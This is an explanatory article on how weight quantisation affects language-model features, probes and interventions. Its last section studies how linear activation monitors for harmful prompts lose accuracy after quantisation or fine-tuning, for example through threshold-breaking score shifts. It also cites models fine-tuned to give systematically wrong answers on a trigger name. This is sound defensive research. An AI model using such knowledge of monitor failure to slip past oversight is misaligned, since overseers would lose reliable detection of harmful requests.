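# How weight quantisation affects internal features and their causal use in language models

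## Weight quantisation and the internal features of a language model

Weight quantisation compresses a language model by storing each of its weights, the numbers learned in training, in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. A quantised model often answers nearly as well as the original, but it is less clear whether it computes its answers in the same way. In particular, it might stop using a feature that researchers can still read from its activations.

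Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each text, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a property of the input, or of the output the model is about to produce, that the activations represent. For example, a feature might be that a sentence is in French or that the reply will be a refusal. Activations may carry information that no later step of the computation uses, so being able to read a feature from them doesn't show that the model uses it.

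Engineers quantise a model's weights to save memory. For example, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 GB at 16 bits, while a high-end B200 graphics processor has 192 GB (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*). At 4 bits the same weights need about 88 GB, plus some overhead. Engineers then check the quantised model's behaviour by comparing its benchmark scores or perplexity with those of the full-precision model, which is the original with 16-bit floating-point weights. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of a text, and lower is better. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, points out that hardly anyone tests whether features found in the full-precision model survive the rounding. The existing studies are mostly preprints from 2025 and 2026 on open models of 9 billion parameters or fewer, and several have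 a single author.

### Rounding a weight

The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It takes a set of weights that will share one scale, finds the largest absolute value among them, and divides that value by the largest integer that the bit-width allows. For $b$ bits:

$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right)$$

The scale $s$ is the gap between neighbouring values that a weight can take after rounding, so no weight moves by more than half of $s$. The computer stores the integers and one copy of $s$, and multiplies each integer by $s$ when it needs the weights. The integers run from −127 to 127 at 8 bits, from −7 to 7 at 4 bits, and from −1 to 1 at 2 bits.

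If a unit has the weights 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 and receives the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 1, its output is the weighted sum 0.70 − 0.62 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.24.

| Bit-width | Scale | Weights after rounding | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | none | 0.70, −0.31, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.700, −0.309, 0.121, 0.039 | 0.243 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.70 |

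At 4 bits the smallest weight rounds to zero, but the errors partly cancel. Rounding −0.31 to −0.30 raises the output by 0.02, and rounding 0.12 to 0.10 lowers it by the same amount. At 2 bits the unit's only negative weight rounds to zero. That weight accounted for most of the subtraction, so the output nearly triples.

The bit-width alone does not determine the damage, though. *TTQ* (2026) sets out a common variant that spaces the levels evenly between the smallest and the largest weight, rather than symmetrically around zero. Applied to the same four weights at 2 bits, it allows the values −0.31, 0.03, 0.36 and 0.70, and the output comes to 0.13. That is still a large error, but far smaller than the one in the table. (Conventions differ in minor ways too: Lin and colleagues divide by $2^{b-1}$, without subtracting 1.)

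### Group size and the common methods

If the millions of weights in a real weight matrix all share one scale, a single large weight makes the rounding coarse for all the others. *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the weights into groups of fixed size, for example 128 input channels, and give each group its own scale. The group size is the number of weights that share a scale. If the four weights above are split into two pairs, the second pair gets a 4-bit scale of 0.017 instead of 0.10, so the weight 0.04 rounds to 0.034 instead of 0. The output is then 0.254, which is closer to the true 0.24 than the 0.20 in the table.

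Smaller groups use more memory because each group needs its own scale. *QLoRA* (2023) calculates that one 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, and that quantising the scales themselves cuts this to 0.127 bits. *Variable Bit-width Quantization* (2026) notes that in the limiting case of one weight per group, rounding changes nothing at any bit-width, because the scale records the weight itself.

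Beyond group size, the widely used methods differ in where they put the rounding error.

GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) is designed to preserve each layer's output rather than each weight. It runs a small calibration set of texts through the model, collects the inputs $X$ to a layer with weights $W$, and looks for rounded weights $\hat{W}$ that make $\|WX - \hat{W}X\|^2$ small. It rounds the matrix column by column, adjusting the remaining weights after each column to offset the error. Lin and colleagues, who propose a rival method, warn that this fitting can distort learned features on texts unlike the calibration set.

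AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) is based on the observation that between 0.1% and 1% of the weights matter far more than the rest. It finds them by looking for input channels with large activations rather than large weights. Before rounding, AWQ multiplies the weights of those channels by a factor and divides the matching inputs by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged. The group's scale barely changes, so the rounding error on the important channels shrinks by roughly that factor. Too large a factor increases the group's scale and therefore the rounding error on the other weights, so AWQ searches for a compromise.

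NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat), introduced in *QLoRA*, changes the spacing of the levels. Trained weights are roughly normally distributed around zero, so NF4 places its 16 levels closer together near zero, and each level is meant to receive an equal number of weights. Yoshida (2023), in *NF4 Isn't Information Theoretically Optimal (and that's Good)*, argues that this placement is not optimal, because the distribution of the scaled weights depends on the group size. He also found that sets of levels that do receive equal numbers of weights give worse language models than NF4.

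GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. It supports several storage schemes at different bit-widths. The common ones divide the weights into small blocks and give each block its own scale, so a large weight affects the scale of only its own block. Lin and colleagues classify llama.cpp's approach as group-wise 4-bit integer quantisation.

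Weight quantisation compresses a model's weights. Activation quantisation also rounds the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. In a W4A16 model, the processor converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, so the activations are vectors of the same size and format as in the original model. Researchers can therefore use the same tools on the original and quantised models, and any difference in their activations on the same text comes from the rounded weights.

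### How a weight error reaches later layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), holds one vector for each token position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes an update, and adds the update back. The update has two parts: an attention module brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, a small network, transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a running sum (leaving out normalisation):

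$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself and the other terms are the updates. Layers add to the stream and never overwrite it, so whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer writes something that offsets it.

That goes for errors as well. Suppose the unit in the worked example writes its output to one coordinate of the stream. The 4-bit model adds 0.20 where the full-precision model adds 0.24, and the stream carries an error of −0.04 from that point on. The next layer then goes wrong for two reasons: it has rounded weights of its own, and it reads a shifted input. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, express this as $\Delta h_\ell = \Delta h_{\ell-1} + \Delta u_\ell$, where $\Delta h$ is the error in the stream and $\Delta u_\ell$ the error in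 the update that layer $\ell$ adds. In terms of size,

$$\|\Delta h_\ell\|^2 - \|\Delta h_{\ell-1}\|^2 = \|\Delta u_\ell\|^2 + 2\,\langle \Delta h_{\ell-1}, \Delta u_\ell\rangle$$

The last term determines how fast errors build up. It is positive when the new error points the same way as the old one, so the total grows quickly, and negative when the two point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

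*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) derives an upper bound in which every later layer multiplies an early error by a factor greater than 1. Errors in trained models seem to grow much more slowly than that. Chen and colleagues rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, to a 4-bit format and found that over the first 48 layers, cancellation between new and existing errors offset about half of the newly added squared error. This cancellation comes from training, since the same architecture with random weights showed almost none and ended with an error 5.5 times as large, although its individual weights were rounded just as accurately. The cancellation also reduces the final error. When the researchers kept the size of each new error in the middle layers but removed the part that opposed the existing error, the relative error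 at the last layer nearly tripled.

Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, gives a more pessimistic account, in which quantisation noise accumulates in the residual stream and the divergence from the 16-bit model grows faster than linearly with depth. I don't think the two accounts flatly contradict each other. Singh's single-author preprint mainly covers bit-widths below 4 and measures divergence between probability distributions, while Chen and colleagues measure the length of the error vector at 4 bits. Even if about half the error cancels, much remains. On either account, the later layers of a quantised model read from a stream that differs from the original and whose features may have shifted.

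### Tools for reading and changing features

Much interpretability research treats a feature as a direction in activation space along which the feature's value varies. Projecting an activation $h$ onto this direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues regard this treatment as a useful approximation that holds for some features but fails for others, which may have a curved or otherwise more complicated shape.

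The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference in means. A researcher collects activations on examples that have a property and on examples that lack it, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. In two dimensions, for example, if the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0).

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to read a feature from a model's activations. It computes a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, and training adjusts the probe's weights until the sum separates labelled examples, such as true statements from false ones. High accuracy on new examples shows that a simple calculation can extract the information from the activations.

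Unlike probes and differences in means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need labelled examples of a property chosen in advance. An SAE is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, often with many thousands of entries. Its training objective rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. Duan compared precisions without training anything new. He passed the activations of the full-precision and quantised models through the same SAE, on the same tokens, and compared how each feature responded.

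To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the model's activations and measure the effect on its output, such as the change in the probability of the correct answer. Activation patching replaces the activation at a chosen layer and token position with one from another run, then continues the computation. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) adapted this to quantisation in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* by copying activations from the full-precision model into the quantised one. If this restores the correct answer, the later layers of the quantised model can still use full-precision activations.

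In ablation, the researcher sets an activation to zero or to its average value, or removes only its component along one direction, and observes how the output changes. In the toy space, removing the component of the activation (2.5, 4) along the direction (2, 0) leaves (0, 4), the component at right angles to that direction.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model generates text, to shift its behaviour. The new activation is $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength; with $\alpha = 1$ the toy activation becomes (4.5, 4). A well-known case uses the difference between the mean activations on prompts that a model refuses and on prompts that it answers. Adding this direction makes refusals more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. With a quantised model, the researcher can either reuse a direction from the full-precision model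 or compute a new one from the quantised model's own activations. If the old direction fails and the new one works, the feature's direction has changed but the model still responds to the feature.

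## The difference between a readable feature and a used one

Rounding the weights could change how readable a feature is, how much the model uses it, or both, so the two need separate definitions and measurements.

### Decodability and causal use

Decodability is how accurately a linear probe can read a feature from the activations. Take the activation $h$ at one layer and token position, and a feature $z$ that is either present (+1) or absent (−1). The probe has weights $w$ and an offset $b$, and its guess is the sign of $w \cdot h + b$. The feature's decodability is the share of correct guesses on examples outside the probe's training set:

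$$D = P\big(\mathrm{sign}(w \cdot h + b) = z\big)$$

Many studies report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that any such figure depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model.

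Researchers can test a quantised model with a frozen probe, which they train on the full-precision model and apply unchanged, or with a retrained probe, which they train from scratch on the quantised model's own activations. If a feature moves to a new direction but stays just as distinct, the frozen probe loses accuracy and the retrained probe doesn't. A retrained probe therefore shows whether the information is still present, while a frozen probe shows whether it can still be read from its original direction. The later layers of a quantised model are much like a frozen probe, because they were trained on full-precision activations and the methods described so far don't retrain them after rounding.

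Causal use is how much the model's output changes when the feature changes and the rest stays fixed. A common way to put a number on the output is the margin, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the alternative. If $m(h)$ is the margin when the model continues from activation $h$, and $\tilde{h}$ is the same activation with the feature removed, then

$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[m(h) - m(\tilde{h})\big]$$

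where the average runs over examples. Some studies report the flip rate instead, the share of examples on which the model's answer changes.

A dissociation occurs when $D$ stays the same across two precisions while $C$ falls.

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the component does, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Ablation, which removes a feature, tests necessity. Patching, which inserts the feature's activation into another run, tests sufficiency if the activation comes from a run that contains the information and goes into one that lacks it. If a model holds the same fact in two directions and can answer from either, ablating one doesn't change the answer, but patching it into another run would produce the answer. A feature can also be necessary without being sufficient. To answer "What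 is the capital of France?", a model needs both the country and the relation, so removing "France" ruins the answer, but inserting "France" into a run about the weather won't produce "Paris".

### From "a probe reads it" to "the model uses it"

An accurate probe shows that the model uses the feature only if several other assumptions hold, and each of them can fail.

One premise is that the probe found the information in the activations rather than learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary had a random label. A probe can only solve the control task by memorising each word's label. A small neural network reached 97.3% on parts of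 speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its high accuracy on the real task proves little. A linear probe reached 97.2% and 71.2%. This much wider gap is a good reason to prefer linear probes, though 71.2% on random labels still reflects a lot of memorising.

The control task also changed how ELMo's first two layers compared. Probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real-task and control-task accuracy was wider on the second. A small difference in probe accuracy between two weight precisions may likewise come from how easily the probe can memorise.

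A model's activations may contain information that the model has no use for. Belinkov notes that probes recover a good deal of information from models with random weights, which have learned nothing. He also describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where every example had the same value of some linguistic property. The property couldn't help with the task, yet probes could still learn to read it from the models' activations.

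The inference also assumes that later layers read the feature from the place where the probe found it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on the rest, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words from its final activations.

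| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

A probe can detect quite accurately whether a word starts a phrase, but BERT predicts words just as well when that information is removed. Part of speech is only slightly easier for a probe to detect, yet removing it makes BERT's predictions far worse. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the property hurt predictions.

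BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite the null result for phrase starts. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them, in which case the final activations hold information that is no longer needed. The table also covers only words that BERT could see in its input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, a small loss but larger than the one from random removal. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance does not prove that information is unused, because the model may hold another copy or reach the same output by another route.

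Finally, the probe's direction has to be the one that later layers use. Many different directions can separate the same examples, because an activation has thousands of coordinates. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, varying only the strength of the penalty on large probe weights. All the probes reached at least 98% accuracy on their training data. The researchers then listed the 30 SAE features with the largest weights for the probe with no penalty, and did the same for the probe with the strongest penalty. Of all the features listed, only 7% appeared on both lists. At most one of these two probes can closely match the direction the model itself uses for truth, and we can't tell which from their accuracy.

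A feature that a probe can read is still a reasonable candidate for one the model uses. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues, who found that models' predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract.

### When the intervention misleads

Conversely, an intervention can push the activations into a state that the model never produces on any text. The output may then change because the intervention disrupted the model's computation, whether or not the model normally uses the feature.

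To remove syntactic dependency labels, which describe how a word relates to the rest of its sentence, amnesic probing removed 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so nearly all the damage came from the number of dimensions removed. Removing part-of-speech information did more damage than the matching random control, although the control accounted for almost half of the drop.

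Inserting activations carries the same risk. The Patchscopes method copies an activation into an unrelated prompt so that the model puts the activation's content into words. Barez and colleagues note that the copied activation can take the model outside its normal range and distort the result. In steering, the risk grows with the strength $\alpha$.

Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this with a coherence check. They interpreted an intervention only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. The check is rather weak, since a model that answered "False" to everything after an edit would pass, and in one run 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False". Their comparison of edit sizes is more convincing. Removing one set of 16 features flipped about twice as many answers as removing another, although it took away less than half as much of the activation.

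### The gap in full-precision models

Tiwari and colleagues gave factual statements to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, at its original precision and instructed it to judge them incorrectly. At layer 20, a single direction separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing this direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use it, but most answers stayed the same without it.

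To find out which SAE features account for the effect, the researchers then ranked all 16,384 by how closely each one aligns with the truth direction and, separately, by how sensitive the margin is to each one.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the truth direction | 6.8% |
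| 16 random features | 0.7% |

The 16 features high on both lists recover two-thirds of the full effect. The 16 most aligned features recover only about a third, although removing them changed the probe's reading more than three times as much. Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires, so a well-aligned feature that barely fires can rank high.

The researchers chose the better set partly by its influence on the output, so its stronger result is not surprising. However, removing the features that ranked highest on sensitivity alone flipped only about 5% of answers. A third method suggests that the title overstates the case against probes. The researchers selected 16 features by how much each one contributes to the probe's reading, counting both alignment and activation strength. Removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as removing the whole direction. These results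 all come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one kind of prompt.

Xun (2026), in the single-author preprint *Lagged Coupling*, tracked the gap between readable and used features during training. Xun tested eight published training snapshots of each of six open Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Within 1,000 training steps, a probe could read the target variable with an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of adding random directions. The difference was not significant in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and snapshot.

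The steering results hardly show representations becoming causal, despite the preprint's subtitle, *Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal*. Four of the five significant results came early in training and went the wrong way. The fifth, in the 12-billion model at step 8,000, was positive but had gone by the next snapshot. With 48 comparisons, about two would cross the threshold by chance. The measurements are also coarse, because the largest effect in the study is smaller than the typical effect of a random direction in the two largest models. A repeat on another model family, OLMo-2, counted only as "weak" support under rules that Xun had fixed in advance.

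Xun shows the difference more clearly in the same study by measuring how well the model's own answer scores separate right from wrong answers. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC of these scores rose from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.91 over the course of training, while the probe's AUC was near 1 throughout. Early in training, the activations therefore held information that the output did not reflect. However, a variable this easy to read after 1,000 training steps may be a surface property of the prompts.

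A model can also be trained to give an answer that differs from the one encoded in its activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". Final-layer probes could read the correct answer almost as well in Bob's prompts (AUC 0.862) as in Alice's (0.867). The best probe trained only on Alice's prompts also worked well on Bob's, which is the same kind of test as applying a frozen probe to a quantised model.

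Mallen and colleagues compared probes with outputs and did not intervene, so this doesn't show that the models ignored the truth in Bob's prompts. In their addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A model could well compute the true sum first and use it to get the wrong answer. A mismatch between a probe's reading and a model's output therefore doesn't measure causal use either.

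### A toy model

Suppose the coordinate $x$ along a feature's direction is 3 when the right answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no", plus noise of standard deviation 1. A probe that guesses "yes" when $x$ is positive goes wrong only when the noise shifts $x$ by more than 3 towards the other answer, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

A later layer reads the same coordinate and multiplies it by a gain $g$. The result pushes the model towards "yes", while a rival signal of strength 1 pushes it towards "no". The margin is

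$$m = g\,x - 1$$

and the model answers "yes" when $m$ is positive. Now suppose that quantisation leaves the activations alone but cuts the gain from 1.0 to 0.2.

| | Full precision ($g = 1.0$) | Quantised ($g = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Push from a feature of size 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Margin after the rival push | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Margin with the feature removed | −1.0 | −1.0 |
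| Causal use $C$ | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| "Yes" questions answered correctly | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The feature now loses to the rival, and the model gets nearly every "yes" question wrong. The probe's accuracy is exactly what it was.

A benchmark would reveal the failure in this example, but only because of the rival push. Without it, the model would answer "yes" whenever $x$ is positive and would be right 99.9% of the time at either gain. Its causal use of the feature would still have fallen by 80%, and any opposing push above 0.6 would usually override the feature. Ablation would detect this change, but the probe and the benchmark would not.

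The toy model also shows the converse problem, which can arise when steering a quantised model. To raise the margin by 3, a researcher has to add 3 to $x$ in the full-precision model but 15 in the quantised one. Adding 15 moves $x$ from 3 to 18 on a typical "yes" example, but $x$ rarely exceeds 6 naturally. In a real model, other components read the same activation, so an edit that large could have various side effects.

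### How quantisation could cause a dissociation

Quantisation might weaken a feature's hold on the output in at least three ways, and they would look different in an experiment.

Quantisation may rotate the feature's direction away from the one the later layer reads. The layer then receives the feature scaled by the cosine of the angle between them. At about 78 degrees the cosine is 0.2, which gives the same push of 0.6 as in the table. A retrained probe would learn the new direction and stay at 99.9% accuracy, while a frozen probe would drop to about 73% (if the noise is equally large in all directions). Smaller shifts are harder to detect. At 37 degrees the push falls by a fifth, from 3 to 2.4, but the frozen probe is still right 99.2% of the time.

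Alternatively, rounding the later layer's own weights may reduce its response to a feature that arrives intact, as in the table. In that case neither probe loses accuracy. Patching in the full-precision activation can distinguish this from a moved direction, because an intact later layer responds with the full push of 3, while a damaged one still gives only 0.6.

A rival signal may also grow. If the rival's push rises from 1 to 4, the margin falls from 2 to −1 and the answer changes to "no", although the feature's push is still 3. Whether this counts as a dissociation depends on the measure of output. Removing the feature still lowers the margin by 3, so $C$ is unchanged. But the answer is "no" with or without the feature, so the flip rate for such examples falls to zero. If a study reports only flips, the model will appear to have stopped using the feature. In real transformers, the residual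 stream is rescaled before each layer reads it, so a rival that makes the stream vector longer also shrinks the feature in the next layer's input, and the margin effect falls as well.

### Comparing two precisions

To test for a dissociation, a researcher measures a feature's decodability and intervention effect at both precisions and compares the two changes. The examples, layer, token position and output measure must be the same each time. In the toy model, decodability does not change, but causal use falls to a fifth of its original value.

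Measuring the effect of quantisation on a feature requires comparing the quantised model with the full-precision one. Suppose the truth direction were readable in a 4-bit version of Gemma, but removing it flipped only 18% of answers. Quantisation would not have caused this gap between readability and use, because the full-precision model has the same gap.

| Decodability (retrained probe) | Causal use | Likely interpretation |
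|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The feature survived the rounding |
| Unchanged | Lower | Dissociation |
| Lower | Lower | The feature itself has degraded |
| Lower | Unchanged | The model reads something that the probe misses |

A frozen probe helps show whether the direction has moved, and so does intervening on both the old direction and a new one. Each intervention also needs a control with random directions at each precision, because a quantised model may be more fragile under any edit. Even with these controls, a fall in causal use could be part of a general decline, and further controls are needed to rule that out.

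A very accurate probe can miss a feature getting weaker. Suppose quantisation shrinks a feature from 6 to 3 but doesn't change the noise or the reader. Probe accuracy falls from practically 100% to 99.9%, which most studies would report as no change, while the feature's effect on the answer halves. This would look like a dissociation between readability and use, even though the activations have changed and the reader hasn't. The distance between the two groups of examples, measured in standard deviations of the noise, would reveal the loss because it also halves.

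## Whether linear probes still work on quantised models

Some developers use linear probes as activation monitors, which read a language model's activations as it runs and flag problems such as harmful requests. A monitor needs little compute and can flag a request before the model has written anything. If the developer later quantises the model but keeps the old monitor, it becomes a frozen probe.

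### Safety monitors at 8 and 4 bits

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested such probes on four tasks in two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks were detecting harmful prompts, detecting personal information, distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them, and distinguishing high-stakes from low-stakes situations in synthetic texts. Each probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers between 4 and 24. For every combination of model, task and layer, Duan trained five probes on different random samples of the training data.

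He then quantised or fine-tuned the models, ran the same held-out prompts through them, and scored the new activations with the old probes. The fine-tuning used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Each cell in the table gives the result of testing one probe on one changed model.

| Change to the model | Models | Cells | Median change in AUC | Cells that lost 0.05 or more |
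|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integers or NF4 | Both | 480 | −0.0021 | 1.5% |
| GPTQ or AWQ | Qwen only | 240 | −0.0059 | 3.3% |
| W8A8 | Qwen only | 120 | −0.0062 | 0.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Both | 720 | −0.0374 | 43.3% |
| LoRA fine-tuning on an NF4 model | Both | 240 | −0.0571 | 53.8% |

Only 16 of the 840 quantisation cells (1.9%) lost 0.05 or more in AUC, and none fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. After fine-tuning, 13.75% of cells did. Quantisation had little effect at any of the six layers.

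The 840 cells cover only 168 separate combinations, because the five probes in each set share most of their training data and all of their test prompts. Duan calculated the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9% figure (1.2% to 3.1%) as if all 840 cells were independent, so it is probably too narrow. He found no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 versions of Gemma, so the results for those three methods come from a single model.

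Duan retrained the probe on the fine-tuned model's own activations in 42 cells. The retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so most of the information was still there but in a different direction. A second repair also worked and needed no labelled examples. Duan ran the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, fitted a map from the fine-tuned model's activations to the original's, and applied the original probe, unchanged, to the mapped activations. Fine-tuning affected the personal information probe most, lowering its AUC by 0.13 to 0.15. The map restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally.

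Duan suggests that quantisation disturbs probes less than fine-tuning does because quantisation methods aim to reproduce the original model's outputs, whereas fine-tuning aims to change them. This is plausible, but he didn't test it. He also didn't intervene on any feature, so the results concern decodability and not causal use. On two of the four tasks, the median AUC at full precision was above 0.98, so those probes may have missed some rotation or weakening of the features, as in the toy model.

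### What a stable AUC can hide

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, whereas a monitor has to flag individual examples, usually by comparing each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe gives two harmful prompts the scores 3 and 1, gives two harmless ones −1 and −3, and flags anything above zero. If quantisation adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, every score changes by $w \cdot c$. If this change is 4, the scores become 7, 5, 3 and 1. The harmful prompts still rank highest, so the AUC is still 1, but the monitor now flags the two harmless prompts as well.

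In the preprint *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) points out that some quantisation methods add constant offsets to activations. To compare such a shift with a weakened signal, he created artificial data with 1,200 examples in 64 dimensions and changed the activations in known ways.

| Change | AUC | Accuracy at the old threshold | Accuracy at a refitted threshold | Regression slope |
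|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Large uniform shift | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 | 1.00 |
| Signal weakened to 0.6 of its size | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.69 |
| Signal weakened to 0.3 of its size | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 | 0.45 |

The shift leaves the AUC at exactly 0.8037 while accuracy falls almost to chance. Weakening lowers the AUC because the signal shrinks relative to the noise in other directions. (If every score shrank by the same factor, the ranking would not change and neither would the AUC.)

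A drop in accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two has happened. Varshney recommends running the same examples through both models and regressing the quantised model's scores on the full-precision ones:

$$s_{\text{quantised}} = a + k \, s_{\text{full}} + \text{error}$$

A uniform shift changes the intercept $a$ but leaves the slope $k$ at 1, and the points lie exactly on the line. Weakening the signal lowers the slope below 1 and scatters the points. The slope understates the weakening, since it is 0.69 when the signal has shrunk to 0.6, because the probe's score also depends on directions that the weakening did not affect.

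After a shift, refitting the threshold is enough, and recovers 91% of the lost accuracy in the constructed example. However, refitting lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points even when nothing has changed. After weakening, refitting the threshold recovers only 17% to 37% of what retraining the probe would. Retraining works better because the new probe can give the weakened direction more weight.

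The example doesn't show how often quantisation causes either problem, but it does limit what Duan's result means for a working monitor. His comparison of quantisation with fine-tuning rests on AUC, which doesn't show whether the old thresholds are still right. Duan also measured recall, the share of positive examples that a probe catches, with no more than 1% of negatives wrongly flagged. The harmfulness probe's median loss was 0.10 in recall but only 0.024 in AUC. Those medians pool quantisation with fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of rounding, but they suggest that a small fall in AUC can matter a good deal for a monitor that must avoid false alarms.

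### Frozen probes at their original threshold

A preregistered study, published on an online forum in 2026 by an independent researcher, measured probe accuracy at the original threshold as well as AUC. It used Qwen3-4B-Instruct with weights quantised to 8, 4 and 3 bits by round-to-nearest.

The study concerns what its author calls welfare-relevant indicators. In some of the test conversations the user repeatedly rejects the model's work, and in others the model has a tool for ending the conversation. One probe predicts whether the model will use the tool, and another predicts whether a second language model will rate the replies as highly frustrated. These labels describe what the model writes or does, and the author does not claim that the model experiences anything. A control probe predicts the topic of the task. Every version of the model processed the same transcripts, written by the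 full-precision model, so any difference in the activations came from the weights.

| Frozen probe | AUC at 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
| Frustration | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Task topic (control) | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

The first probe's accuracy changed by −0.1 percentage points at 8 bits and +0.4 at 4 bits. For frustration, the change in accuracy differed from the control probe's by +0.1 points at 8 bits and +1.0 at 4 bits. None of these differences was statistically significant. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect ranged from 1.2 to 5 points, depending on the comparison. A large loss at 4 bits looks unlikely for this model, but a loss of about a point could have gone unnoticed, so the author's conclusion that no effect exists goes a little too far.

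At 3 bits, the accuracy of the probe for ending the conversation fell by 15 points, while its AUC fell by only 0.05. The author takes this to mean that most of the damage was a shift in the scores, as in Varshney's constructed case. The 3-bit model was barely working, with a perplexity of 511 compared with 18 at full precision, but the control probe still identified the topic almost perfectly. Topic is probably easy to recover from the words of the prompt alone, so activations may still encode it even when they are useful for little else.

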